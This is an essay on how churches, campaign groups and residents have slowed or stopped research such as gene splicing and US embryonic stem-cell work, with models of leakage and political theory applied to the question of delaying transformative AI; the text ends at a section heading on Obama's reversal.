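# Civil-society groups as regulators of dangerous research: what their campaigns have stopped, and whether they could hold back transformative AI

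## What it means for groups outside government to regulate research

Governments, funders and universities regulate research. Groups with no official power over science also regulate it, in a looser sense, by campaigning to slow, defund or stop particular lines of work. Churches, anti-abortion organisations, environmental groups, residents and dissenting scientists have run such campaigns, many of them about biology and lately some about artificial intelligence. People disagree about how much these campaigns change, partly because "regulate" can mean anything from starting a discussion to closing a laboratory.

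On 20 June 1980, the heads of three American religious associations wrote to President Carter about genetic engineering, just after the Supreme Court had allowed living organisms to be patented. They led the Protestant National Council of Churches, the Jewish Synagogue Council of America and the United States Catholic Conference. They warned that nobody might be able to "recall" a new life form the way a regulator withdraws a chemical, and wrote that no government agency was exercising adequate oversight. They did not ask for a ban, but wanted people from across society to consider the matter and advise the government. Carter's science adviser took the request to the existing President's Commission on ethical problems in medicine and research, which agreed to study the subject even though its legal mandate did not cover it.

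Its report, *Splicing Life* (1982), called the religious leaders' complaint about oversight "well founded" because at least 15 federal agencies had some actual or potential involvement in genetic engineering, and none had the job of looking at the whole field. But the commissioners disagreed with the letter about the technique itself. They saw neither a "fundamental danger" to the world or to human values nor any current or planned use that was wrong in itself, and the research continued.

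### Agenda, rule and veto

Civil-society groups are organisations that are neither state bodies nor businesses. They include churches, campaign groups, professional societies and residents' associations. When people credit such a group with "stopping" research, they often conflate three largely unrelated powers.

One power is to put a matter on the agenda, which the religious leaders had in 1980. Another is to shape what a guideline, ordinance or statute contains. In the same period, for example, there was loud public argument in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over a gene-splicing laboratory that Harvard planned to build. The city then adopted an ordinance that applied the federal safety guidelines to companies as well as universities and set up a local committee to oversee the work. Laboratories could operate if they met the conditions.

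The power to veto a project is much rarer. An actor with this power is a gatekeeper, meaning that its refusal is enough to stop a line of research. A funding agency is a gatekeeper for work that nobody else will pay for. A city council can be one for a laboratory inside the city limits, but it can't stop the same laboratory from opening in the next town. Civil-society groups seldom have a veto themselves, so they usually have to persuade or frighten a body that has one into using it.

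Sociologists who study protest make similar distinctions. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) divides lawmaking into agenda setting, content, passage and implementation, and reports that protest has the most influence on agenda setting. Getting a question discussed is therefore weak evidence that a group could stop research.

A second letter, sent three years after the 1980 one, supports this. Some 60 Christian leaders, from Jerry Falwell of the Moral Majority to Jim Wallis of the left-leaning Sojourners, asked Congress to prohibit genetic engineering of human germline cells, the cells that pass genes to descendants. Christianity Today's *Diverse Christian Leaders Unite against Genetic Engineering* (1983) described signers from almost every branch of American Christianity. According to Whitesides's *Religion, Genetics, and the Evolving American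 Experiment with Bioethics* (2009), the activist Jeremy Rifkin had written the letter, many signers later recanted and admitted that they had never seen it, and the coalition fragmented almost at once. It achieved less by asking for a ban than the three officials had achieved in 1980 by asking for a study, even though it was a broader alliance.

A moratorium falls between a rule and a permanent veto: it halts work until a set date or until stated conditions are met. In 1974 leading molecular biologists published a letter urging colleagues to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and proposed lifting the halt for most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The people who called for this pause were also doing the research, an advantage that outside groups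 do not have.

### Six levers

A group that cannot refuse permission itself has to act on research through something else. There are six main levers.

A public funder can change or stop research that depends on its money by withholding the money or attaching conditions to it. The federal gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 worked this way. They bound researchers with federal grants, while private companies complied voluntarily. Legislation applies to every laboratory in the jurisdiction, whoever funds it, and is enforced by the threat of penalties, but it needs a majority to pass. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills related to recombinant DNA in the 95th Congress alone, and no bill to regulate the research passed in those years.

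Courts can intervene in research when a judge finds that a project, or its official approval, breaks an existing law. Judges may decline to go further. In the patent case that provoked the 1980 letter, opponents argued before the Supreme Court that genetic engineering posed "grave risks," and the justices answered that elected officials should weigh such risks.

Customers, investors and suppliers can put market pressure on a laboratory by making its work unprofitable. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) argues that movements also sometimes change government policy by targeting the companies and institutions that oppose a reform, rather than the politicians who would vote on it. Site permission is a more local matter, since a council, landowner or licensing authority can refuse a site for a laboratory or field trial.

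The last lever is stigma, which leads researchers to drop or disguise a topic because being associated with it might harm them. It is the hardest lever to see from outside, and *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner 2008) is one of the few attempts to measure it. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five grants, four of them on sexual behaviour, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. His amendment failed by two votes. That autumn a congressional staff member sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants, most of them on sexual behaviour, drug use and other subjects related to HIV. The Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, later said it had written the list. The NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

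The campaign had lost by any official measure. Kempner then interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed all 162 whose grants had come under attack. Of the 82 who answered, about half said they now removed "red flag" words from their applications. One said, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Such rewording disguised the research but may not have changed it much. But 17 per cent, or about 14 people, had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, another 7 per cent had reframed their work to make it less sensitive, and four reported changing jobs because of the affair. About a tenth said the attack had strengthened their commitment.

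These figures are uncertain because half of the researchers did not reply, those who felt harmed may have been more inclined to reply, and there was no comparison group of similar scientists who were not on the list. Still, the campaign appears to have stopped some studies, even though it cancelled no grants.

### Wrong in itself, or dangerous

People who want a line of research stopped usually think either that it is wrong in itself, as opponents of destroying human embryos do, or that it could cause a catastrophe, for example through an escaped pathogen or an AI system that nobody can control. The President's Commission built much of its analysis on this distinction, and observed that weighing risks against benefits makes little sense to someone who objects to the act rather than its results.

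Evidence of safety can overcome only one of these two objections. Fear of gene-splicing accidents faded as experiments accumulated without injuring anyone, and the NIH gradually relaxed its rules until, for most experiments, opponents had to prove danger. But no safety record could win over someone who opposes embryo research because they believe an embryo is a human being. A method that doesn't use embryos can satisfy that person, even if it is no safer in any other respect.

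People who object to research for different reasons also object to different research. In October 1982 Pope John Paul II told the Pontifical Academy of Science that he approved of gene splicing when it aimed to help people with chromosomal diseases. In the same address he condemned experimental manipulation of the human embryo "in the most explicit and formal way". Someone worried only about catastrophe might well have objected more to gene splicing than to embryo experiments, because an engineered microbe can spread, unlike an embryo in a dish.

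A group that objects to research because it involves an act the group's teaching forbids may never campaign against research that is merely dangerous. Making a virus more transmissible or training an AI system need not involve any forbidden act, and the group's members did not join to campaign on laboratory safety. The long American campaign against research on human embryonic stem cells (cells from an early embryo that can become any cell type in the body) may therefore show what a determined movement can obstruct, but it does not show that the same movement would oppose dangerous research on pathogens or AI.

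The line is imperfect. The religious leaders of 1980 wrote about human dignity and uncontrollable organisms on the same page, and some recent religious campaigns on AI also mix the two kinds of concern.

### Funding limits, legal bans and deployment

A funding limit withholds public money from research that can still legally be done with other money. A legal ban makes the research unlawful, whoever pays for it. News reports and campaigners often call both "bans".

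American policy on high-risk pathogen research is a current example. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), directed at "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that give a pathogen new and more harmful abilities. The order cited the risk of catastrophe, including "widespread mortality". The detailed policy followed in summer 2026. It bars federal money for seven kinds of research, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). They include work that could make a pathogen spread more easily, the revival of extinct pathogens such as the 1918 influenza virus, and "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life-science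 grants for up to five years. This is a severe penalty for a university that depends on such grants, but the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and the administration would need Congress to act to cover them. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, identifies the same gap in the rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

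The important part of the gap is leakage, the share of blocked research that is replaced by work with other funders, in other places or using other methods. Legal bans can also leak, across borders. The President's Commission argued against halting gene splicing partly because researchers and capital "would probably shift to other countries" if the United States stopped.

Leakage matters more for some objections than for others. A taxpayer who does not want to pay for the destruction of embryos benefits from a funding limit even if a private foundation pays for all the research instead. But a restriction that only moves an experiment elsewhere does not protect someone who fears a pandemic, and may leave them worse off if the new laboratory has weaker safeguards.

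Stopping research also differs from stopping deployment, meaning the sale, release or use of what the research produces. If a regulator refuses to approve a new crop, the knowledge of how to make it remains, and a later government can reverse the decision. Blocking deployment may be enough if the danger comes from planting the crop over millions of acres. But it does not prevent harm in the laboratory, where a pathogen can escape before anyone has thought of a use for it and embryos are destroyed before there is a therapy to approve. For AI, whether blocking deployment would be enough depends on whether a system could do serious damage during training and testing, before release.

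### What would count as evidence

The claim that a group held back research compares what happened with what would have happened without the campaign, which nobody can observe. By the standard Amenta and colleagues set for historical cases, a researcher has to show that the movement changed political leaders' plans, the content of proposals, the votes on them, or how quickly or in what way officials carried them out.

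The 1980 letter passes the first of these tests unusually well, because the commissioners themselves wrote that it had prompted their study and that the subject lay outside their mandate. Most campaigns leave far less evidence of their influence. Still, some inquiry might have come without the letter. The Supreme Court ruling had made the subject news, scientists had been warning about it for years, and Carter was facing an election in which, Whitesides suggests, he could hardly risk offending religious voters.

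Several kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each has weaknesses. Political theory predicts which groups should win and why, but doesn't show whether they did. Documents and case histories can trace who persuaded whom, though usually for one campaign at a time. Counts of scientific publications can show whether a field slowed down after a restriction. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected group with the change over the same period in a similar group that the restriction did not affect. Its reliability depends on how well the two groups match. Comparisons across many campaigns guard against generalising from one famous victory. Surveys and experiments measure whether a message changes opinion, but not whether that change stops any research. The current AI campaigns are the most relevant cases, but it is too early to know their full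 effects.

Nearly all the research on movements' influence has a selection problem. Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles from leading sociology journals, covering 54 cases of movements trying to influence the state, and all but four cases showed at least one positive effect. That high success rate partly reflects which movements researchers chose to study. Only 3 of 24 analyses of organised labour, black civil rights and feminism, three of the most prominent American movements of the twentieth century, found weak influence or none, compared with 13 of 30 analyses of other movements. We should not expect a small group opposed to one type of experiment to do as well as the civil rights movement.

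A campaign's effect is harder to judge in research than in most policy fields, because lines of research often end without outside pressure. An experiment fails, a rival method turns out cheaper, or funding moves elsewhere, and a campaign running at the time may claim the credit. It is just as easy to miss an effect that a campaign did have. The studies that Kempner's respondents decided not to pursue appear in no list of cancelled grants, so a historian working only from official records would have concluded that the campaign against them achieved nothing.

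## What political theory predicts about their power

Political scientists and economists have long asked why small groups so often beat large ones, and their answers give some hope to campaigners against a line of research. Theories about the history of technology give them less hope, because they imply that useful technologies eventually arrive whatever anyone does. Both could be right, since campaigners could win a vote or a negotiation this year and still fail to stop the technology over a century.

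### Small groups and large ones

Many American political scientists once believed that larger groups would eventually prevail over smaller ones. Arthur Bentley, who founded their "group theory" in 1908, imagined a few owners of heavy wagons damaging a town's roads at the taxpayers' expense. He thought the taxpayers were "bound to win" and would force the owners to fit wider tyres, even if many taxpayers never heard of the dispute.

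Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone forces them to or rewards them separately for taking part. In a campaign for better roads, for example, each taxpayer would gain a little whether or not he helped, so he has good reason to leave the work to others. A small group may act, though it will usually do less than would be best for its members.

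Suppose a rule would cost ten firms $1 million each and save ten million people $2 each. The public would gain twice what the firms would lose. But each firm could sensibly spend much of that $1 million lobbying against the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon for $2. Walker (1983) credits Olson with explaining why individual incentives for political action are generally so weak, and with showing that the burdens of taking part differ greatly between social groups.

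The people with the most to gain from research are often future patients, who can't organise because they don't yet know they will be ill. Scientists in the field are a smaller and more motivated group, and companies join them once there is something to sell. A campaign should therefore meet less resistance while a field is young.

Opponents have the same difficulty, however. Nobody earns money from a cancelled experiment, and people worried about catastrophe are in the worst position because everyone would benefit from avoiding an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster. On Olson's reasoning, nearly everyone will therefore leave the campaigning to someone else.

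Olson explained the large lobbies that do exist by arguing that their political power is a by-product of their other activities. This seems to fit churches well. People join a church for worship and company, and its leaders can also use its staff, buildings and mailing list to oppose a bill. A new group opposing one kind of experiment has to build all of these from scratch.

But Olson thought his theory "not particularly useful" for religious and philanthropic organisations, which have purposes beyond their members' interests. Someone who opposes embryo research because they believe it kills human beings is not calculating a personal return. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), the sociologists Oliver and Marwell also dispute the claim that size is a handicap, since larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. If they are right, a big movement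 can succeed with a few committed members, even if most of its supporters do nothing.

### Veto points and long campaigns

A group's strength also depends on the institutions it faces. In 1990 the political scientist Ellen Immergut compared the politics of national health insurance in Sweden, France and Switzerland. Doctors' associations resisted government programmes in all three countries, but they had the most success in Switzerland, where opponents could force a referendum. Immergut attributed the difference to veto points, the stages at which somebody can stop a proposal, rather than to how powerful the doctors were. George Tsebelis later argued more generally that policy is harder to change when more actors have to agree and when their preferences lie further apart.

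Veto points protect existing policy. Research is usually legal until someone prohibits it, so a legislature with many veto points protects scientists from a group that wants a ban. Every bill to regulate gene splicing in the 1970s failed, which fits this pattern.

Public money is different because Congress has to vote on it every year, and an opponent can attach a condition to a spending bill that other members feel obliged to pass. Toomey's amendment against NIH grants, which narrowly failed, was attached to such a bill. Once such a condition becomes routine, scientists need a majority to remove it. We should therefore expect campaigners to win funding limits more often than legal bans, and those limits to last longer than their popularity alone would explain.

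Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, set out in 1988, deals with these longer periods. Sabatier thought researchers need to follow a policy for a decade or more to understand why it changed. Over that time, the main actors are coalitions of officials, legislators, campaigners, journalists and scientists who share basic beliefs about the policy and coordinate to some degree. He divided these beliefs into layers. In his account, people almost never give up their deepest moral convictions, and they hold nearly as firmly to their basic position on the policy. As evidence comes in, they adjust only secondary matters, such as how strict a particular safety rule should be.

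On this account, new evidence rarely causes major policy change by itself. Such change usually requires an outside shock, such as an election, an economic crisis or a disaster, and a coalition that then exploits it. For a dangerous technology, a warning shot (a visible accident that stops short of catastrophe) could be such a shock.

The framework predicts that groups have more power if they can wait for a political opening. A church that opposes embryo research on principle can keep opposing it through twenty years of defeats and be ready when a sympathetic president takes office. A coalition that agrees on only one demand, such as Rifkin's 1983 alliance of Christian leaders, is more fragile.

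### Bargaining with firms

Campaigners can also try to change a company's conduct by pressuring it directly, without relying on government or the law. The economist David Baron called this "private politics". In a model he published with Daniel Diermeier in 2007, an activist group chooses a target firm and makes a demand. It threatens harm if the firm refuses and promises a reward, such as public praise, if it agrees. The firm decides whether to fight.

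Whether a firm gives in depends largely on whether the campaign would cost it more than the concession. If a boycott would probably cost a food company $8 million and dropping one ingredient would cost $5 million, the company should drop the ingredient, even if most of its customers have no opinion about it. If dropping it would cost $500 million, the same boycott would achieve nothing. Campaigners can expect to do best against firms with a famous brand and a product they can easily replace. A laboratory that sells to other businesses or to a defence ministry has few customers who might be shamed into leaving.

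Such bargains sometimes grow into standing rules for an industry. David Vogel calls these rules "civil regulation", which covers codes of conduct, certificates and labels, such as those for forest products, that bind companies without the force of law. He judged that these schemes had made up for some failures of government but could not replace it, partly because compliance was uneven. Uneven compliance is a serious weakness when the aim is to stop research altogether, since a single company that refuses to sign may be enough to produce the technology, and it would have less competition.

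### Would the technology arrive anyway?

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposed the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If funders neglect one route, researchers may find another, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds.

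Bostrom noted that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while the rest of science carried on. A permanent ban would depend on the second possibility. The conjecture is also only about obtaining a capability, and Bostrom said explicitly that people might have one and not use it.

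Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that technology "merely opens the door" and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, a society can decline a powerful technology for as long as its rivals also decline it or cannot reach it. Once a rival adopts the technology and grows richer or stronger, the society has to follow or risk losing its resources. Leaders often anticipate this and adopt the technology before anyone threatens them, so the pressure can be strong even when wars are rare.

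Dafoe's main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for roughly 250 years, restricted firearms and kept most foreigners out. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships and cannon to demand trade. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government took over and set out to copy Western industry. Dafoe describes Japan's choice as "time limited" by how long the West refrained from forcing a different one. He overstates when he says Japan forgot how to make guns, because Japanese gunsmiths never stopped working. But the country did fall far behind militarily and reverse course under threat.

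Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this kind of argument, which they call technological determinism. When they study an invention closely, they find competing ideas, dead ends and choices that could have gone otherwise. Dotson (2015) treats the belief that certain technologies are unavoidable as a product of social processes, and notes that scholars widely recognise determinism's antidemocratic slant. A citizen who thinks a technology is coming regardless has little reason to vote or protest about it. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technical paths, and argues that more paths are viable than we tend to assume.

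Dafoe argues that the two sides disagree because historians who compare centuries see trends, while those who read the minutes of meetings see decisions. This is plausible, but it makes determinism much less useful for judging a particular campaign, which takes place at the scale where decisions matter. Premodern cases are also weak evidence for the opposite view, because ideas and machines now cross borders much faster.

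The pressure Dafoe describes also varies between technologies. A state that gives up an advanced weapon may lose a war, but rivals seem unlikely to punish a state for giving up one method of deriving stem cells, particularly if another works nearly as well. AI is more like an advanced weapon, because governments expect military and economic advantages from it.

### Inevitable, but when?

Even if a technology is certain to arrive, a campaign might delay it by years. Harrison (2023) makes this point in *Efficacy of AI Activism* against the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, who argues in *The Coming Wave* that attempts to contain general-purpose technologies have failed in the long run. Suleyman's own examples include the Ottoman Empire, which he says had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's centuries of isolation. Harrison asks how long the long run is, and suggests that even a short pause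 in AI development could be vital if people used it to make the technology safer.

Bostrom and Dafoe both allow for delay. Under Bostrom's conjecture, the choice of which research to fund can bring a capability sooner, and he says the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Dafoe's example involves a delay of two centuries.

Dafoe gives a reason to expect shorter delays in computing. Researchers had the basic methods for training neural networks long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. If nobody had thought of those methods, he argues, the falling price of computing would have let any doctoral student experiment until someone found them. A restriction on a field like this gets harder to maintain each year because more people can do the forbidden work.

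### How scientists respond to funders

When a campaign cuts off public money, scientists may find other funders or describe their work differently. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, built a model that helps predict when companies would take over the research. The model is about who controls research, but its logic also applies to funding bans.

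In the model, an idea must pass through a series of stages before it becomes a product. Scientists like to choose their own approach and will accept lower pay to do so. A university lets them choose, so it pays only the basic wage R, but they may all pursue something interesting that does not advance the idea. A company can order them to take the practical approach, but it has to pay extra because they may dislike it. If α is the probability that a scientist would have chosen the practical approach anyway, and z is the extra pay that would make up for doing less attractive work, the company's wage is R + (1 − α)z.

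In the paper's example, a drug is worth $10 billion after ten successful stages, and a scientist costs $100,000 a year in academia or $200,000 at a company. At the last stage, wages hardly matter compared with the drug's value, so a company should run the project and keep everyone on task. After the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine will succeed, so success at that stage is worth about $10 million.

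Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scientist working for a year on the practical approach has a 1.5 per cent chance of completing the first stage. The expected value of that year is $150,000, which is less than the company would have to pay the scientist. If an academic scientist has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the practical approach, the expected value falls to $120,000, but this is more than the university would have to pay. The work is therefore worth doing at a university but not at a company. If a campaign removes the university's funding at this stage, no profit-seeking firm will take over the work, whereas near the end of the chain a firm would do so at once.

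Charities, state governments and foreign funders don't need a profit, however, and scientists who care about controlling their work have a strong motive to seek funding from them. Gans and Murray (2011), in *Funding Scientific Knowledge*, model how funders' conditions and scientists' preferences determine which projects take public money, and find that public agencies' choices can have paradoxical effects. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, expect scientists to be most likely to undermine a restriction when their field is "hot", other money may be available, and they largely disagree with the reasons for the restriction. They tested this on American stem-cell research, which met all three conditions, and found that it declined at first and then recovered.

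### A worked example of leakage

A simple calculation shows how much leakage matters. Suppose a country does a share s of the world's research in a field, a campaign cuts that country's work by a fraction c, and other funders, places or methods replace a fraction r of what was lost. World effort then falls by

s × c × (1 − r).

If the research would have taken T years at the original rate, and the cut lasts throughout, it now takes T ÷ [1 − s × c × (1 − r)] years.

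In this hypothetical example, the country does a third of the world's research and the campaign cuts that work by 40 per cent. If none of the lost work moves elsewhere, world effort falls by about 13 per cent, and a programme that would have taken ten years takes about 18 months longer. If 75 per cent of the lost work moves elsewhere, world effort falls by about 3 per cent and the delay is about four months. The last column of the table shows the delay if the country's work stopped completely.

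| Share of lost work replaced (r) | Delay if the country's work falls by 40% | Delay if it stops completely |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 months | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 months | 2 years |
| 75% | 4 months | 11 months |
| 100% | none | none |

With these numbers, a 40 per cent cut with no leakage achieves more than a complete national halt from which three-quarters of the work leaks. A campaigner who wants to slow progress worldwide, rather than change one country's conduct, should therefore worry about r at least as much as about winning a stricter rule at home. The delay also depends on how long the restriction lasts. A 40 per cent cut that lasted only three years, with no leakage, would cause a delay of about five months.

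The formula assumes that a dollar or a scientist contributes as much in one place as in another. But if the country has the only laboratory able to do a crucial experiment, halting that laboratory could cause a much longer delay. The formula also assumes that progress is proportional to effort. But research groups often duplicate each other's work, and when they do, losing some of them delays progress less. If progress rose only with the square root of effort, for example, the 18-month delay would shrink to about nine months.

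Leakage is also unlikely to stay constant. It may be low in the first year, while scientists are still looking for new funding, and high by the fifth. It could exceed 100 per cent if a rival government responded to a ban in one country by investing more than the campaign had removed.

### Where campaigns should be strongest

Together, these theories predict that civil-society groups have most power over research that is early, publicly funded, tied to a particular site and easy to do without. Early work has few companies to defend it or take it over. Publicly funded work depends on regular votes, which opponents can try to influence. Harrison also suggests that protest has most leverage early, particularly when universities are involved, because they are probably more sensitive to public pressure than corporations with large investments to protect.

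Olson's reasoning about small groups implies that the site of research matters. People who live beside a proposed laboratory bear most of the local risk, while the benefits are spread over everyone who might use its discoveries, so the neighbours have more reason to attend the council meeting than the beneficiaries do. Their council can also refuse permission, which matters most when the researchers need a rare landscape or a facility that takes ten years to build.

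Research is easy to give up when a substitute exists or when a country would lose little money or security by stopping it. Firms then have less reason to resist a campaign, and governments have less reason to fear a rival that continues the research.

These conditions can work against each other. Early research is easier to stop, but few people have heard of it and it has seldom hurt anyone, so campaigners lack the shock that Sabatier thought major policy change usually needs. By the time an accident provides that shock, the field may have investors, customers and a place in military plans. Harrison suggests that the best time for AI protests may have been the 2010s, when universities dominated the research. Large companies now lead it and governments compete over it, which should make it hard to stop, although its dependence on a few choke points, such as advanced chips, could partly offset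 this.

Theory alone can't predict how long a delay will last. Aghion and colleagues give a reason to expect little commercial leakage from early research, while Furman and colleagues give reasons to expect a lot from a fashionable field with other funders. Human embryonic stem-cell research in 2001 was both early and fashionable, so a theorist could have predicted either a long delay or a brief one.

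## The campaign against embryo research in the United States, 1994 to 2026

To obtain human embryonic stem cells, researchers usually take an embryo about five days old, a hollow ball of one or two hundred cells, and remove the inner cluster that would have grown into a body. This destroys the embryo, but the removed cells can keep multiplying in a dish for decades, and laboratories can share the resulting "line" without destroying another. Most of the embryos come from fertility patients who had more than they needed.

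People who believe that a human life begins at fertilisation see research that destroys embryos as killing one person to help others. Many of their opponents think that an embryo with no nerve cells has a much weaker claim to protection, especially if a fertility clinic would otherwise throw it away. Neither side has persuaded the other, and American politicians have mostly argued about whether taxpayers should pay for the research.

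### The two coalitions

Organisations that already campaigned against abortion led the opposition. Richard Doerflinger, a policy specialist at the Catholic bishops' conference, testified to Congress on embryo research over many years. The Southern Baptist Convention, the country's largest Protestant denomination, passed resolutions against it. Focus on the Family, the ministry of the psychologist James Dobson, broadcast the argument to a large evangelical audience, while the National Right to Life Committee and the Family Research Council lobbied in Washington. None of these groups had to recruit members for this campaign, an advantage that Olson's by-product theory would predict.

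The coalition also acquired its own scientific experts. The group now called Susan B. Anthony Pro-Life America set up a research arm, the Charlotte Lozier Institute, in 2011. David Prentice, a cell biologist who worked for the Family Research Council and then the Lozier Institute, argued for years that stem cells from adult tissue such as bone marrow were already being used to treat patients, while embryonic stem cells were not. Legislators who did not share the bishops' view of the embryo could accept that argument.

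Patient groups did much of the lobbying on the other side. The Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation could send parents of sick children to Congress, and the actors Christopher Reeve and Michael J. Fox spoke about their own conditions. Nancy Reagan, whose husband had Alzheimer's disease, lobbied Republicans. These people were already ill or caring for someone who was, so they could organise in a way that future patients may not be able to. Scientific societies joined them. Religious groups were on both sides, since several religious bodies also joined the patient groups, including the Episcopal Church, the Presbyterian Church (USA) and the main American union of Orthodox synagogues.

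### A rider on a spending bill

Before 1993, federal rules required an ethics board to approve any grant for research on embryos fertilised in the laboratory. The government had let the board lapse in 1980, so nobody could approve these grants. Congress removed the requirement in 1993, and the NIH appointed a panel to advise it on what to fund.

In September 1994 the panel recommended funding some research on leftover embryos and, in a few circumstances, on embryos created for research. Opponents sent the panel tens of thousands of letters. The idea of creating embryos for research also troubled people outside the anti-abortion movement, including the Washington Post's editorial writers. On 2 December President Clinton ruled out federal money for creating embryos but left the NIH free to fund work on leftover ones.

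By then the Republicans had won both houses of Congress. Two of their congressmen, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, attached a condition to the health department's budget. The Dickey-Wicker amendment bars the department from paying to create embryos for research, or for "research in which" embryos are destroyed. Clinton signed it in January 1996 as part of a stopgap bill that kept the government open after two shutdowns. Congress has renewed it every year since. The coalition got its most durable restriction from a bill that the president could hardly refuse, as theories of veto points would predict.

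The rider did not make embryo research illegal. When James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first derived human embryonic stem cells, in 1998, he used money from a company, Geron, and a laboratory separate from his federally funded one.

Thomson's success also exposed a gap in the wording. In January 1999 the health department's chief lawyer, Harriet Rabb, advised that stem cells are not embryos. She concluded that the NIH could pay for research on the cells if somebody else paid to destroy the embryo. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organisations still call this reading an "unjust and unethical" workaround and compare using the cells to receiving stolen goods. But the reading survived, and every later dispute about federal money for embryonic stem cells has depended on it.

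### Bush's compromise and his two vetoes

The NIH issued rules for such grants in August 2000, but George W. Bush became president before it had awarded any. In May 2001 he wrote to an anti-abortion foundation that he opposed federal funding for stem-cell research that involved destroying living embryos. In July Pope John Paul II urged him in person to reject the research. Patient groups, scientists and some anti-abortion senators, such as Orrin Hatch of Utah, pressed him to allow the funding.

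On 9 August 2001 Bush announced on television that the federal government would fund research only on stem cell lines that already existed, "where the life and death decision has already been made", so its funding would give nobody a reason to destroy another embryo. He said that more than 60 lines qualified, but only about 20 turned out to be available. Scientists could still use newer lines with non-federal money.

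The policy divided the coalition. The president of the bishops' conference called it morally unacceptable, while the National Right to Life Committee and Dobson welcomed it. Bush gave the movement less than its most consistent members wanted, but more than a majority in Congress would have given it four years later.

In May 2005 the House of Representatives voted 238 to 194 to fund research on newer stem-cell lines from leftover embryos. The Senate's Republican leader, Bill Frist, could have blocked a vote on the bill. Frist was a transplant surgeon who opposed abortion and had backed Bush's policy in 2001, but on 29 July he announced that the policy needed changing and he would support the bill. Dobson accused him of betrayal. Frist was considering a run for president and needed the voters Dobson addressed, but the threat of losing them was evidently not enough to stop even a close ally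 from supporting the bill.

The Senate passed the bill in July 2006 by 63 votes to 37, with 19 Republicans in favour. Bush vetoed it the next day, the first veto of his presidency, at an event with children whose parents had adopted them as frozen embryos. A Christian adoption agency had arranged many of these adoptions, and the coalition could point to the children in response to the patients who testified for the other side. The House then voted 235 to 193 to override the veto, 51 votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

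Congress passed a similar bill in 2007, after Democrats took control, and Bush vetoed that too. Later that year Thomson's group and a Japanese team under Shinya Yamanaka reported that they had turned human skin cells into cells that behaved much like embryonic stem cells. Biologists call the converted cells induced pluripotent stem cells. The coalition could now argue that destroying embryos was unnecessary as well as wrong.

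### Defeats in the Senate and the states

The coalition also sought legal bans, with much less success. Its main target was research cloning, in which a scientist puts the nucleus of a patient's cell into an egg to make an embryo that matches the patient, then takes stem cells from the embryo. The House voted to ban all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, and Bush supported the ban, but the Senate never passed it.

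Most senators would probably have voted for a ban on producing cloned babies. A group less committed to its principles could have accepted that, but the coalition rejected it because it would have let scientists clone embryos as long as they then destroyed them. Supporters of research cloning rejected a wider ban that covered research as well. Neither side had the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, and the United States still has no federal law against human cloning, whether for reproduction or research.

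Congress did pass one legal ban, in 2006, with no votes against it. The law prohibits acquiring tissue from a human pregnancy begun for research. Nobody was known to be doing this, so the ban didn't threaten any laboratory's work, and patient groups had no reason to oppose it.

Bush's policy provoked a large attempt at state level to replace the missing federal money. Robert Klein, a Californian property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71, which asked voters to let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. The Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, endorsed it. The Catholic bishops opposed it, alongside some feminists and critics of the biotechnology industry, but the opponents had far less money than Klein's campaign. Proposition 71 passed in November 2004 with 59 per cent of the vote. Opponents then sued, and their lawsuits delayed the programme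 by keeping the state from selling the main bonds until 2007.

Missouri was more conservative, and legislators there had repeatedly tried to outlaw research cloning. In November 2006, 51 per cent of its voters approved Amendment 2, which amended the state constitution to make any stem-cell research legal under federal law also legal in Missouri. Jim and Virginia Stowers, who had founded a medical research institute in Kansas City, paid for nearly all of the roughly $30 million campaign in favour. Catholic dioceses and Baptist churches organised against the amendment and almost won with a fraction of that budget. Although the research was now legally protected, the institute later shelved a planned expansion, citing the state's political climate.

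The coalition also succeeded in some states. South Dakota made research that destroys embryos a crime in 2000, and Louisiana had protected laboratory embryos by law since 1986. In 2007 New Jersey's voters rejected a plan to borrow $450 million for stem-cell research, though many may have been worried mainly about the state's debts. The states that banned the work had few laboratories doing it, whereas California had many.

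### Obama's reversal and the lawsuit

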